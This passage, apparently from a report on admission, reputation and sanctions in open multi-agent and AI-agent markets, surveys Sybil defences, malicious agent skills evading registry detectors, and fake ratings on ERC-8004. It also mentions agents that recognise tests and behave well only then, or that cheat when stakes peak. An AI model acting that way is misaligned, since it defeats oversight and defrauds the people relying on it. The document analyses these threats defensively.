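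That is a poor result for a network of a million members, and the same group improved it with *SybilLimit* (2008). In this scheme, each member sends out thousands of routes of only about ten steps, and acceptance depends on where the routes end. In simulations with a million members, each link let in roughly 10 false identities. The researchers also proved that no scheme based on such graphs can do much better.

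Both bounds assume that the honest part of the network is so well connected that a short random route could end almost anywhere in it. Real networks are often less connected than this. Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured several in 2010 and found that random routes took considerably longer to spread than the designs assumed. The same year, Viswanath and colleagues showed that these defences in effect accept whoever belongs to the same close-knit community as the member doing the checking. Honest members of a remote community then look like an attacker's false region, so the rule tends to exclude immigrants, newcomers and people with few friends.

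Links are also less scarce than the theory requires if people accept requests from strangers. Boshmaf and colleagues ran 102 fake Facebook accounts for about eight weeks in 2011 and found that friend requests could succeed up to 80% of the time. A link between software agents would have to mean that their principals trust each other, because an agent can accept a thousand requests a minute. An attacker who hijacks an agent also gains its principal's links. With 50 links, the attacker could get about 500 false identities past SybilLimit without deceiving anybody else.

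In exchange, the method needs no issuer or documents. Members only have to know their own contacts, but they have to trust one another's choice of contacts.

### Inspection before entry

A gatekeeper can also examine the agent itself by reading its code, requiring certification from an accepted authority, or giving it test tasks.

Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no program can read the code of every other program and work out whether it will ever do a given forbidden thing. A gatekeeper can get around this by accepting only programs that arrive with a mathematical proof of good behaviour, which is quick to check even if it was hard to write. George Necula proposed this in 1997 under the name proof-carrying code. It works for precise properties, such as never touching another program's memory, but nobody knows how to state "will not defraud its customers" in that form,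 let alone prove it about a large language model. A digital signature on the code is easier to obtain, but it shows only who published the code and that nobody has changed it since. If the agent runs on its owner's computer, the gatekeeper also needs evidence that the certified version is the one running.

Tests have a different weakness. They can show that an agent is able to defraud, but no number of honest sales can rule it out, because the agent may behave differently when it matters. Reid and colleagues emphasise that ruling out an ability would require exhaustive testing against an opponent who is trying to avoid discovery. Suppose an agent misbehaves only when an order contains a certain ten-digit number. A tester who tries a million random numbers has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. Passing 300 tests doesn't put a limit on the failure rate here either, because a hostile developer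 will make sure that the tasks that matter don't resemble the tests. An agent may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

Public registries of skills show how well inspection works in practice. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with programs attached, that teaches an agent a task such as summarising a spreadsheet. The agent follows the instructions with all its permissions. Skills should be easier to inspect than agents, because the gatekeeper can usually read everything in the folder. Even so, in February 2026 researchers found that a campaign called ClawHavoc had distributed hundreds of malicious skills through ClawHub, the public registry for the agent framework OpenClaw.

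Several groups then searched the registries for more malicious skills. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 on ClawHub and observed that attackers republish the same skill under new names and authors. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 that disguised their purpose behind legitimate-looking functions. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 across seven registries, including 262 previously undisclosed in three registries that claimed to run security checks. These counts may overlap, and none of them shows how many malicious skills the checks had stopped.

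Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six automatic detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, most of them made for earlier tests. The table shows five of the detectors, each with the language model that gave it the best overall score. ClawHub's own engine uses fixed rules and no language model.

| Detector | Who uses it | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
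|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | ClawHub | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skillspector | ClawHub and SkillMD | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| skill-scanner | SkillMD | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter | No registry | 7.0% | 6.3% |

The skill-scanner detector misses only 4.9% of malicious skills, but malicious skills are so rare that most of the skills it blocks would be harmless. An earlier survey of 98,380 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. At that rate, 100,000 skills would include 160 malicious ones. Skill-scanner would catch 152 of them and miss 8, but it would also block nearly 17,800 harmless skills, so only about one in 120 blocked skills would be malicious. The real proportion of malicious skills is probably higher than the survey could confirm, but it would have to be many times higher for them to make up most of the blocked skills. On ClawHub,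 skillspector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it had audited. Users who see that warning so often will probably learn to ignore it.

Many of the mistakes concern a skill's purpose, which is harder to judge than its code. One detector blocked a telephone-call skill for sending a secret key to an outside service, although that service had issued the key and needed it to recognise the user. When skill-vetter and AI-Infra-Guard missed malicious skills, they had usually detected the suspicious behaviour but classified it as harmless. People also find purpose hard to judge. When Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills from the survey, they could confirm only 95 as malicious and judged 34 to be harmless.

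An attacker can also design a skill to get past vetting. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, generated 1,070 harmful skills and found that 2.5% got past both an automatic code check and the safeguards of the language models that used them. The researchers did not submit these skills to a registry, so the figure doesn't measure any registry's vetting. But an attacker needs only one skill to pass, and can test privately against a public detector until one does. Some registries don't check skills at all, including SkillsMP, which lists more than four million skill files and runs no scanner.

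Inspecting a newcomer's code works best against careless attackers and known tricks. It reveals the code, and possibly trade secrets, to the gatekeeper, whose judgement everyone has to trust. A detector shared by many registries is also a single point of failure, since a skill that evades it gets into all of them.

### Deposits

A marketplace can require each newcomer to post a deposit, which the newcomer forfeits if it misbehaves. Unlike an entry fee, a deposit costs honest members little because they get it back when they leave. It also discourages a cheat from letting spare identities sit out their probation, since each one ties up money. At $500 each, 1,000 identities would tie up $500,000. The lasting cost is smaller, because the attacker recovers the deposit for every identity that isn't caught. If the money could otherwise earn 5% a year, the attacker would lose $25,000 in annual interest,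 compared with $25 for an honest newcomer with one identity.

Deposits also give a principal a reason to behave even if it pays anonymously, because it still has money to lose. This makes them one of the few rules compatible with both privacy and punishment. The size of the deposit needed depends on how much misconduct would earn and how likely it is to be detected.

How well deposits work depends largely on who decides that misconduct has occurred. Misconduct is easy to establish in proof of stake when a member signs two contradictory histories, because the signatures are the evidence and software can impose the penalty. A late delivery leaves no such evidence. A program on a blockchain can hold the deposit and pay it out according to fixed rules, but somebody still has to report to it whether the goods arrived. Whoever does so can be bribed or mistaken, and a judge who keeps part of what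 it confiscates has a reason to find fault. Honest members can also lose deposits through errors. On Ethereum, most penalties for contradictory signatures seem to have fallen on operators who accidentally ran the same key on two machines.

Deposits exclude well-intentioned people who can't afford them. An insurer could provide the deposit and charge a premium based on the person's record, as insurers do for building contractors. Zhu and colleagues list insurance alongside staking as an incentive for agents. The insurer would have to identify its customers, however, so they would lose some privacy.

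### Choosing among them

Many systems combine rules. A marketplace might require a credential, an inspection and a deposit, and an attacker would have to get past all three. Each added rule also makes admission harder for honest newcomers. If each of the three wrongly turned away 10% of them, independently of the others, about 27% would fail at least one. The right combination depends on whether it is worse to admit an attacker or to refuse an honest newcomer. A payment network can refuse strangers and still function, but a public forum that did so would defeat its purpose. The table compares the five rules individually.

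| Rule | False admissions | Wrongful exclusions | Privacy | Central points of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power or stake | Extra names gain nothing, but anyone who can buy or rent enough influence can take control | People with little money have almost no say | Good, since no one needs to give a name | None by design, but large pools can become one |
| Credentials and proof of personhood | Few duplicates, unless people sell or lend credentials; known principals may still misbehave | People without documents, and agents without an issuer | Poor if one key works everywhere; better with blind signatures | The issuer, and any central list |
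| Social graph | Limited by the number of links between honest and false members | Newcomers and members of remote communities | Moderate, since contacts learn about each other | None, but one hijacked member can bring many links |
| Inspection | Stops known tricks; misses abilities that an agent hides | Harmless agents that need sensitive permissions | Poor for the developer, who has to reveal the code | The gatekeeper, and any detector that many gatekeepers share |
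| Deposit | Makes many identities expensive; does not stop a fraud worth more than the deposit | People with little cash, and members who lose money through honest errors | Good, unless an insurer or judge needs a name | Whoever holds the money and judges misconduct |

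## Trust and reputation

An agent that passes every admission rule may still behave badly later, so participants also judge one another by their behavior. A trust score is one participant's numerical estimate of how likely another is to behave as promised. Reputation also draws on other participants' reports. The accuracy of both depends on the record of past behavior, and dishonest participants have an incentive to tamper with it.

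### Counting good and bad dealings

Suppose a buyer's agent has dealt with a seller ten times, and eight of those dealings went well. The simplest estimate of the seller's reliability is 80%, but the same method would give 100% to a seller with a single success. The beta estimate corrects for this by adding one imaginary good dealing and one imaginary bad one:

(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

An agent with eight good dealings and two bad ones has a score of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. A single good dealing gives 0.67, and an agent with no history starts at 0.5. An agent whose score has fallen below 0.5 could therefore improve it by whitewashing, which means rejoining under a new identity.

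The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the record. If the buyer starts by considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, the formula gives the average of that curve. The curve narrows as dealings accumulate, so the same score is more certain when it is based on more dealings. In *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems*, Müller, Meuser and colleagues (2019) therefore attach an uncertainty to each score, which in this case is 2 / (good + bad + 2). They designed their system for vehicles and roadside sensors that exchange traffic information, but the arithmetic is the same for sellers.

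| Good dealings | Bad dealings | Score | Uncertainty | Range that contains the true rate with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.48 to 0.94 |
| 74 | 24 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.66 to 0.83 |

The seller with two dealings may be worth a small trial order, since it could be excellent. For a large order, the seller with 98 dealings is safer because its true rate is unlikely to be much below 0.66.

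The formula assumes that an agent's reliability is fixed and that each dealing is an independent test of it. Müller and colleagues relax the independence assumption by giving less weight to repeated successes among the same partners. A seller that behaves differently when the stakes rise is a bigger problem. A sales agent that fills 200 small orders has a score of 0.995. If it then takes the money for a very large order and delivers nothing, its score falls only to 0.990. Weighting each dealing by its value would lower the score much further, but only after the theft.

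Direct experience is useful because nobody else can add false entries to it, but it takes a long time to collect. A buyer that chose randomly among 1,000 sellers would need 10,000 purchases to average ten dealings with each.

### FIRE's four sources

Trung Dong Huynh, Nicholas Jennings and Nigel Shadbolt designed FIRE (2006), a trust model for open multi-agent systems, to fill the gaps in a participant's own experience. It combines four sources:

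- The buyer's own past dealings with the candidate.
- The candidate's role, together with general rules about that role. For example, the buyer may expect good service from any agent that belongs to its own company.
- Witnesses, meaning other agents that have dealt with the candidate. The buyer asks a few acquaintances, and those that can't help refer it to others.
- References, which are ratings that the candidate has collected from past partners and shows on request.

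*A biologically inspired computational trust model for open multi-agent systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2024) lists FIRE's standard weights as 2 each for an agent's own experience and for role, 1 for witnesses, and 0.5 for references. FIRE then adjusts these weights for reliability, giving more weight to a source that supplies many recent ratings that agree with one another.

Suppose that, on FIRE's scale from −1 to 1, a buyer's own dealings with a seller average −0.4, witness reports average 0.2, and the seller's references average 0.9. The three sources are equally reliable, and no role-based rule applies. A plain average would be 0.23, which makes the seller look acceptable. FIRE gives −0.04 because it weights references much less than the buyer's own experience.

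References have the lowest weight because the candidate chooses which ones to show. A signature can prove that a past partner wrote a reference, but the candidate can still leave out complaints. However, references are often the only evidence a stranger can offer immediately. Witnesses are harder for the candidate to select, but the basic version of FIRE assumes that they tell the truth.

None of the four sources helps much with an agent that has just arrived and has no known role. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) describes two common workarounds. A buyer can give newcomers the average score of existing members, or judge them by other agents with similar visible features, though a dishonest newcomer can copy those features. A good record on one platform also usually doesn't carry over to the next, so honest agents may have to rebuild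 their reputations each time they move.

In Lygizou and Kalles's own model, agents don't exchange opinions, so nobody can spread false rumours. Instead, each provider keeps a record of how well it has done various tasks and accepts only those it expects to do well. But the researchers tested the model with honest, willing agents, and a dishonest provider could accept every task.

### EigenTrust and circles of mutual praise

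A buyer that relies on witnesses has to decide how much to trust each one. In 2003, Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina proposed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off corrupted files as genuine. The method gives more weight to the opinions of participants who have good reputations themselves.

A computer can calculate participants' reputations, even though they depend on one another, by passing trust around in rounds. Each participant divides its trust among the others in proportion to its good experiences with them. In every round, it passes on the trust it has received, split in those same proportions. A participant's reputation is the share of all trust that it holds in the long run.

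Suppose a system has four participants. A gives 90% of its trust to B and 10% to C, perhaps because C once sent it a good file. B gives all its trust to A, while C and D give all of theirs to each other. Each time trust passes through A, 10% of it goes to C and never returns to A or B. If all the trust starts with A, only about 10% remains with A and B after 44 rounds. Eventually, all of it circulates between C and D, even though the only outside support for either is A's small amount of trust in C.

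EigenTrust prevents this by returning part of the trust each round to participants the designers trust in advance. If a fifth of the trust returns to A each round, the scores settle at 0.47 for A, 0.34 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.08 for D. C and D still benefit from praising each other, because trust that reaches them stays for five rounds on average before it returns to A. Returning half the trust each round would cut their combined score from about 0.19 to 0.06, but the scores would depend more on A's opinions and less on everyone else's.

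This fix reintroduces an authority, because somebody has to choose A and everyone has to accept that choice. Kamvar and colleagues suggested choosing a network's first few members, who have little reason to destroy what they are building. Any mistake A makes about whom to trust also affects everyone else. If A trusted B and C equally, C and D would hold 0.59 of all trust, even with a fifth of it returning to A each round.

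### How participants manipulate a record

False praise is easy to produce when anyone can submit a report. A seller with two good dealings and eight bad ones has a beta score of 0.25, and 50 invented successes raise it to 0.85. Similarly, 20 invented complaints lower an honest rival's score from 0.75 to 0.28. Unless the system records who dealt with whom, the rival can't show that the complaints came from strangers.

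A participant can also exploit an accurate record by behaving well for a while and then cheating. Reid and colleagues call this last-mile betrayal when the agent waits until the stakes are highest. Alternatively, a seller can cheat indefinitely by keeping its score just above the minimum buyers accept. If that minimum is 0.75, the seller can cheat in almost a quarter of its dealings.

Some sellers cheat only certain buyers. Suppose a seller has ten dealings with each of ten buyers, serving nine of them well and cheating the tenth every time. Its overall score is 0.89. The nine satisfied buyers truthfully recommend it, which makes the victim look dishonest or unreasonable. A system that discards unusual reports to guard against false accusations would also discard the victim's complaints.

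When reports conflict, the system by Müller and colleagues groups similar ones together and treats the largest group as the reference. This makes sense for vehicles, because all of them should see the same gap in the traffic. It would work less well for rating sellers, since two buyers can honestly report opposite experiences.

Their system also responds quickly when a long-reliable participant suddenly changes, which ordinary reputation systems are slow to handle. A vehicle with an excellent record may develop a sensor fault, or an attacker may take it over. Because the system compares current reports, several participants with modest records can overrule that vehicle immediately. A central broker judges disputes and may use hidden observers that watch the traffic but never report publicly. This method also relies on an authority, because the broker knows every participant's real identity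 and the researchers assume that it is honest.

Collusion makes most of these tactics more effective. Colluders can praise one another for dealings that never took place, or jointly blame a competitor, with each report coming from a different participant. Reid and colleagues warn that colluding agents could also shape the reputation data that newcomers rely on. They add that even when no one lies, agents with good reputations attract more business, which earns them more good reports, so they may stay ahead of newcomers that offer better service.

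### Copying a whole network

A participant that can create false identities can use them to raise its own reputation without partners. In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no non-trivial symmetric reputation function can resist this attack. A reputation function turns reports into scores. It is trivial if it gives everyone the same score, and symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of who rated whom and how, not on the participants' names.

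An attacker with a poor score in a network of 100 members can create 100 false identities that rate one another exactly as the real members do. One of these identities then occupies the same position as the network's most respected member. Because a symmetric rule scores members only by their position, it must give both the same score. The attacker now controls an identity with the highest score in the network, even though no real member has praised it.

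A rule can escape this result by treating some participant as special, as EigenTrust does when it trusts A in advance. Each buyer can also treat itself as special by computing its own scores, with trust starting from itself and spreading through the participants it knows. An attacker can copy the buyer's position, but the buyer's computation will still start from the real buyer.

One reputation method treats trust like water in pipes and scores a participant by the maximum flow that can reach it from the buyer. Suppose the buyer trusts a friend for up to $100, and the friend trusts C for up to $30. C creates 1,000 false identities that trust one another for $1 million each. C and its false identities together can receive no more than $30 of the buyer's trust, because all of it has to pass through the friend's link to C. Cheng and Friedman showed that, under this rule, participants can't raise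 their own scores by adding identities. An attacker can still lower the score of an honest participant whose only connection to the buyer runs through the attacker.

*AgentValve* (2026) describes a design for payments between AI agents with a similar property. False identities can't increase the total credit that honest agents are willing to extend to the attacker's part of the network, no matter how much credit the false identities extend to one another.

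A special starting point is necessary to prevent participants from gaining by creating extra identities, but it is not sufficient. In the EigenTrust example, suppose D is C's second identity. Without D, C's trust would go back to A, and C's score would be 0.04. Creating D raises C's score to 0.10, even though A is still the starting point.

Personal scores also have drawbacks. Two buyers may see different scores for the same seller, so a marketplace has no single score to publish. A new buyer that trusts nobody gets no scores. It could use an established member's scores, but it would then be relying on that member as an authority.

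### What human ratings have shown

Reputation has a much longer track record in human markets than in agent markets. Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser studied eBay transactions from the first half of 1999. Buyers left feedback about half the time, although nobody paid them to, and more than 99% of it was positive. A seller's record helped predict whether later transactions would go wrong, but the score eBay displayed, positive ratings minus negative ones, was far from the best predictor. That score would rank a seller with 1,000 positive and 100 negative ratings above one with 500 positive ratings and no negative ones.

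Resnick and Zeckhauser found that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other on eBay tended to match, which suggests that people returned favours and feared retaliation. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. This protected buyers who complained but removed most of the information about bad buyers.

Resnick and Zeckhauser found that sellers with better records were more likely to sell their goods but didn't get higher prices in the two groups of items examined. In a later experiment with two colleagues, they had an established dealer sell matching lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual identity and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more to the established identity. This gap resembles the dues that Friedman and Resnick predicted for newcomers.

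Ratings can also become less informative over time. In *Reputation Inflation*, Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied an online freelance market. Over about a decade, the share of jobs given the top rating grew from roughly a third to more than four-fifths. Better work doesn't seem to explain most of the increase, since employers were more critical when they gave feedback in private. After the platform started publishing averages of this private feedback, those ratings began to rise too.

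They attribute this to employers not wanting to harm the people they rate. As the average rises, a rating of four stars out of five does more damage, so a considerate employer gives five, which raises the average further. A rating system therefore becomes less informative as its ratings matter more, even if nobody is trying to cheat. It can still expose the worst participants, but telling the good from the mediocre becomes much harder.

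### Language-model agents that gossip

Language-model agents may be generous with praise, even though they have no need to spare anyone's feelings. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested RepuNet, a system in which such agents form opinions of one another and pass them on.

Each test had 20 agents, and most tests used the small model GPT-4o mini. Some agents had instructions to care about the group, and others to look after themselves. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short description of its partner's reputation and scored it from −1 to 1. It could share its opinion with other agents, who could then revise their own. Agents also chose whom to stay in contact with. The language model made all these judgements without using a formula.

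The agents faced three situations. In one, pairs chose whether to cooperate or cheat, and an agent gained most by cheating a partner that cooperated. In another, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving scheme that was inconvenient for them but good for the group. In the third, an investor gave money to a partner, who doubled it and could then break a promise about how to share it. The table shows how often agents cooperated, joined or invested successfully in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

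| Version | Cooperate or cheat | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the benefit came from agents remembering how their own partners had behaved. Gossip added only two to four percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. This may be because, with only 20 agents, they met often enough to learn about one another directly. Gossip would presumably matter more in a market with thousands of strangers.

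In the energy-saving test, about 90% of the gossip was positive. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip and conclude that the agents prefer to share praise. But about 85% of the agents were taking part in the scheme by the end, so there was little to complain about, which weakens the evidence for a preference. The study also doesn't show that listeners gave praise more weight than criticism. Testing that would require giving agents equally strong positive and negative reports about the same participant and comparing how much each changes their opinions.

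If agents in an open system tended to share praise but mostly stayed silent about bad dealings, a cheat would have a short record instead of a bad one, and a newcomer would have trouble telling the cheat from an honest agent with few customers. Agents that run on the same model might all stay silent in the same circumstances.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) points out that RepuNet also relies on including some altruistic agents from the beginning. That paper studies a population of only self-interested agents, which judge one another in open-ended messages, so they can explain the circumstances of an interaction as well as rate it. Ren and colleagues show that reputation can keep a small group cooperating, but their main tests did not include an attacker that creates identities or organises a campaign of false reports.

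### Reputation registries for AI agents

Such attackers are a practical concern on the blockchains that use ERC-8004, the standard for registering agents. The standard has a list of identities and a reputation registry where almost any account can rate an agent. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains 980 ratings from 197 addresses, and no reviewer had withdrawn a rating. By 13 May 2026, the three blockchains examined in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* held more than 155,000 ratings.

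| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Typical cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as probable false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers' ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

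Most ratings therefore provide no evidence that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. A reviewer might have dealt with the agent without attaching proof, so the researchers also looked for payments on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had sent anyone a payment of the relevant kind.

The ratings don't share a scale either. Some reviewers score agents from 0 to 5, others score them from 0 to 100, and hundreds of entries record an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry accepts almost any number and can average all of these together. The most frequently rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

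Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would stop this trick, but an attacker could still submit several perfect scores. To raise an average from m to a target t when there are already n ratings, it needs

n(t − m) / (100 − t)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs just one to reach 90. So does the typical agent on each of the three blockchains, among ratings that appear to use a scale of 0 to 100. On Base, this costs about a quarter of a cent, while the typical agent there had received about 70 cents in payments that the researchers could trace to it.

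Owners are not allowed to rate their own agents, but they can get around this rule by opening new accounts. To detect this, the researchers traced where each reviewer's account got its first funds and flagged groups with a common source. A common source doesn't prove that one party controls a group, since a service that funds its customers' new accounts would produce the same pattern. However, many reviewers in the largest groups gave long lists of agents the same scores and labels, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times, which suggests automation.

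The purpose of these ratings is less clear. On Ethereum, the scores of agents that also had unflagged ratings typically fell by 11 points when the researchers removed the flagged ones, as expected if those were false praise. On BSC, however, such agents' scores typically rose by 9 points, and on Base they hardly changed. Some of the activity may be meant to make the registry look busy. The researchers did not establish whether anyone had lost money by relying on a false score.

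ERC-8004 warns that an average of all ratings is vulnerable to false identities. It is designed for users to choose which reviewers to count, or to rely on outside services that rate the reviewers. Cheng and Friedman's result does not apply to a user who counts only reviewers it already trusts, because that user judges reputation from a personal viewpoint. But the outside services had not yet appeared, and few buyers are likely to know any of the 76 reviewers on BSC.

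*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends several repairs, including fixed rating scales, medians in place of averages, and proof that the rater actually dealt with the agent. A median stops one extreme rating from deciding the result, but it doesn't help when someone can create many identities for almost no money. An agent on Base has about four ratings on average. Five false ratings would outnumber them and cost less than two cents.

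Proof of payment is a better obstacle to false reviews, but a seller can pay itself from a second account and lose only the transaction fees. If the marketplace charges a 5% commission, each false review of a $10 sale costs 50 cents, nearly 200 times the current cost on Base. The most important recommendation is probably to limit the influence of each principal, however many accounts it has. That requires a way to tell principals apart, so a reputation system can't make up for weak admission rules.

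### Whether conduct can justify trust

Reid and colleagues argue that inferring trustworthiness from behaviour is problematic in open environments, because the evidence builds up only over several interactions and a hostile agent can easily manipulate it. They therefore make distrust the default, however cooperative an agent seems at first.

This argument is convincing for agents that plan ahead, such as a seller that fills small orders honestly until a large one is worth stealing. The problem is worse when agents can create identities for free, because the seller can then invent the small orders as well.

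An agent's past record is a better guide to its future behavior when the agent is faulty than when it is malicious. An agent that misreads spreadsheets does not try to hide its mistakes, so its failure rate on ordinary orders is a reasonable guide to how likely it is to fail on the next one. Many participants in an open market will probably be careless or badly built, and a buyer that ignored their records would repeat mistakes that other buyers had already made.

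Reid and colleagues themselves recommend reputation as a control for federated systems, alongside measures such as human approval of large transactions and periods in which either side can cancel. They stress that reputation depends on persistent identities. The two positions are compatible, since an agent's record means more when the agent can't discard it. Open networks often lack the conditions that reputation needs. Zhu and colleagues note that their participants can't assume a common reputation system, and that even a successful job may leave no reliable record for updating anyone's score.

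A good reputation resembles a deposit, because a seller who cheats loses something valuable. Suppose an established seller has sales of $1,000 a month and, like the postcard dealer, earns 8% more than a newcomer would. Its reputation is worth $80 a month. If the seller values each month's income 1% less than the previous month's, its reputation is worth about $8,000 in total. A purely self-interested seller would have little reason to cheat on an order of $500, but good reason to cheat on one of $20,000, whatever its score.

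A buyer could use a seller's reputation to decide how much to risk, and require a deposit from the seller or payment on delivery for anything larger. The buyer would also need to know how much the seller owed to other customers. A seller with a reputation worth $8,000 could accept $5,000 from each of ten buyers on the same day and deliver nothing, even though each order would look safe on its own.

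## Norms, sanctions and limits on what participants can do

A reputation affects an agent only if other participants act on it. A system can also have rules of its own, which its designers can enforce either by making them impossible to break or by punishing whoever breaks them.

### One auction under two rules

Suppose an online auction closes at noon. If its software discards every later bid, the auction uses regimentation, which makes a forbidden action impossible. If the software instead accepts bids until 12:05 but fines the sender of any bid after noon $20, the auction relies on a norm, a rule that participants can break but are meant to follow. *Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, credits this distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, and compares a rule that nobody can break to a law of physics.

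Buyers can treat a fine for late bids as a price. If bidding closes at noon with a leading bid of $300, a buyer who values the item at $400 can bid $310 at 12:01, pay a $20 fine and still come out $70 ahead. Regimentation prevents this by making late bids impossible, but it allows no exceptions. A buyer whose bid was slow to cross the network loses the item, whereas an auctioneer who enforces a norm could look into the delay and waive the fine.

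To collect a fine, the auctioneer must know who sent the late bid and be able to take the $20. Discarding the bid requires neither, which makes regimentation attractive when the bidders are strangers.

However, regimentation works only inside the software. The auction can control when bids take effect because bids exist only on its own computers, but it can't stop a seller from taking the money and keeping the goods. Noriega and colleagues give the similar example of a bank, whose software can ensure that an account is never overdrawn but can't stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

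Anything that happens outside the software therefore needs a norm that also covers what to do after a violation. Guido Boella and two colleagues make this point in their introduction to the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), from a meeting of AISB, a British AI society. They quote an older complaint that specifications often just rule out illegal behaviour, without stating what should happen if it occurs. For example, if an auction's rules only require sellers to ship within three days, nobody knows what to do when a seller misses the deadline.

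### Controlling messages without inspecting agents

An electronic institution is a set of rules for a market or other joint activity, together with software that enforces them. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, illustrates this with a Spanish fish market. It divides the market into scenes, such as registration, the auction and payment. In each scene, agents play roles such as buyer or auctioneer, and a protocol determines which role may send which message and when. The rules also determine which scene an agent may enter next, so a buyer can't bid before registering.

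*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes software that can run any institution specified in this way. All messages between agents go through the software, which checks each one against the current state of the scene and passes it on only if the protocol allows it. In one example, buyers and sellers both name prices, and after each round of bids and offers, a buyer can accept only the lowest offer. Designers can also add time limits that move a scene on, so that a crashed agent doesn't hold up the others.

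AMELI also tracks obligations. For example, a designer can specify that a buyer who wins an auction must send a payment message in a later scene. AMELI records this obligation until the buyer fulfils it. But recording an obligation is weaker than blocking a forbidden message, because the buyer can still fail to pay.

None of this requires access to an agent's code. AMELI accepts agents built in any way and in any programming language, and d'Inverno and colleagues let each agent decide what to say and which activities to join.

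If one central program checks every message, it can become a bottleneck, and everything stops when it fails. Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, avoid this by giving each agent its own controller, a trusted program that handles all the agent's messages and keeps a record about the agent that the agent can't alter. The controller applies the group's rules using only this record and the message, so it doesn't need to consult other controllers.

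The main example is a shared database that too many queries could overload. A regulator gives agents query budgets, parts of which they can pass to one another. If an agent receives 100 units and gives 30 to another agent, its controller lowers its budget to 70 before forwarding the transfer. The controller then subtracts 1 for each query and does not forward the 71st. In an extended version, if an agent sends no queries for ten seconds, the controller returns the rest of its budget to the regulator. The controller can carry out this sanction without the agent's cooperation because the budget exists only in the controller's records.

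These rules also offer some protection against false identities, because new members start with a budget of zero. An attacker gains nothing from extra identities unless the regulator or another member gives them a budget.

Joining the group is voluntary, but if the database accepts only messages sent under the group's rules, anyone who wants to use it must join. Each controller labels the messages it forwards with a short code calculated from the text of the rules. The receiving controller accepts a message only if this code matches its own, which ensures that both apply the same rules.

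Minsky and Ungureanu are mainly concerned with accidental violations, such as those caused by bugs. To stop malicious ones, somebody also has to certify the controllers and the computers they run on, and the controllers have to sign their messages. Otherwise, an attacker could use an altered controller that ignored the budget. Members therefore have to trust whoever certifies the controllers, though not one another's agents. *On Manageability and Robustness of Open Multi-agent Systems* (Minsky and Murata, 2003) later applied law-governed interaction to open multi-agent systems.

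Both approaches control only what agents do by sending messages, although this covers a lot. D'Inverno and colleagues point out that people can play chess by post, since announcing a move is enough to make it, and that in a fish auction the auctioneer's declaration of a sale can trigger the payment. But checking messages cannot establish whether the fish is fresh or detect agreements that participants make elsewhere. If two buyers agree by email not to bid against each other, every message they send to the auction is still valid.

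### What a sanction has to cost

Where regimentation isn't possible, a rule depends on deterrence. A purely self-interested agent obeys the rule if it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain, or

p × S > G,

where p is the chance of detection, S is the sanction and G is the gain. If p is 0.2 and the gain is 10, the sanction must exceed 50. If the system also takes back the gain from the cheats it catches, an additional fine of just over 40 is enough. *Controlling malevolent behavior in open multi-agent systems by means of deterrence theory* (2003) brought this kind of reasoning from economics and public policy to software agents and compared several policies in simulations.

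Satisfying the inequality deters cheating only if the agent has enough to lose. An agent that can leave freely will not pay the fine, so the system can take only what the agent still has in the system, such as a deposit, unpaid earnings or a valuable reputation. If these are worth 30, a fine of 50 takes only 30. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, the agent's expected loss is then 6, so it still comes out ahead by cheating for a gain of 10.

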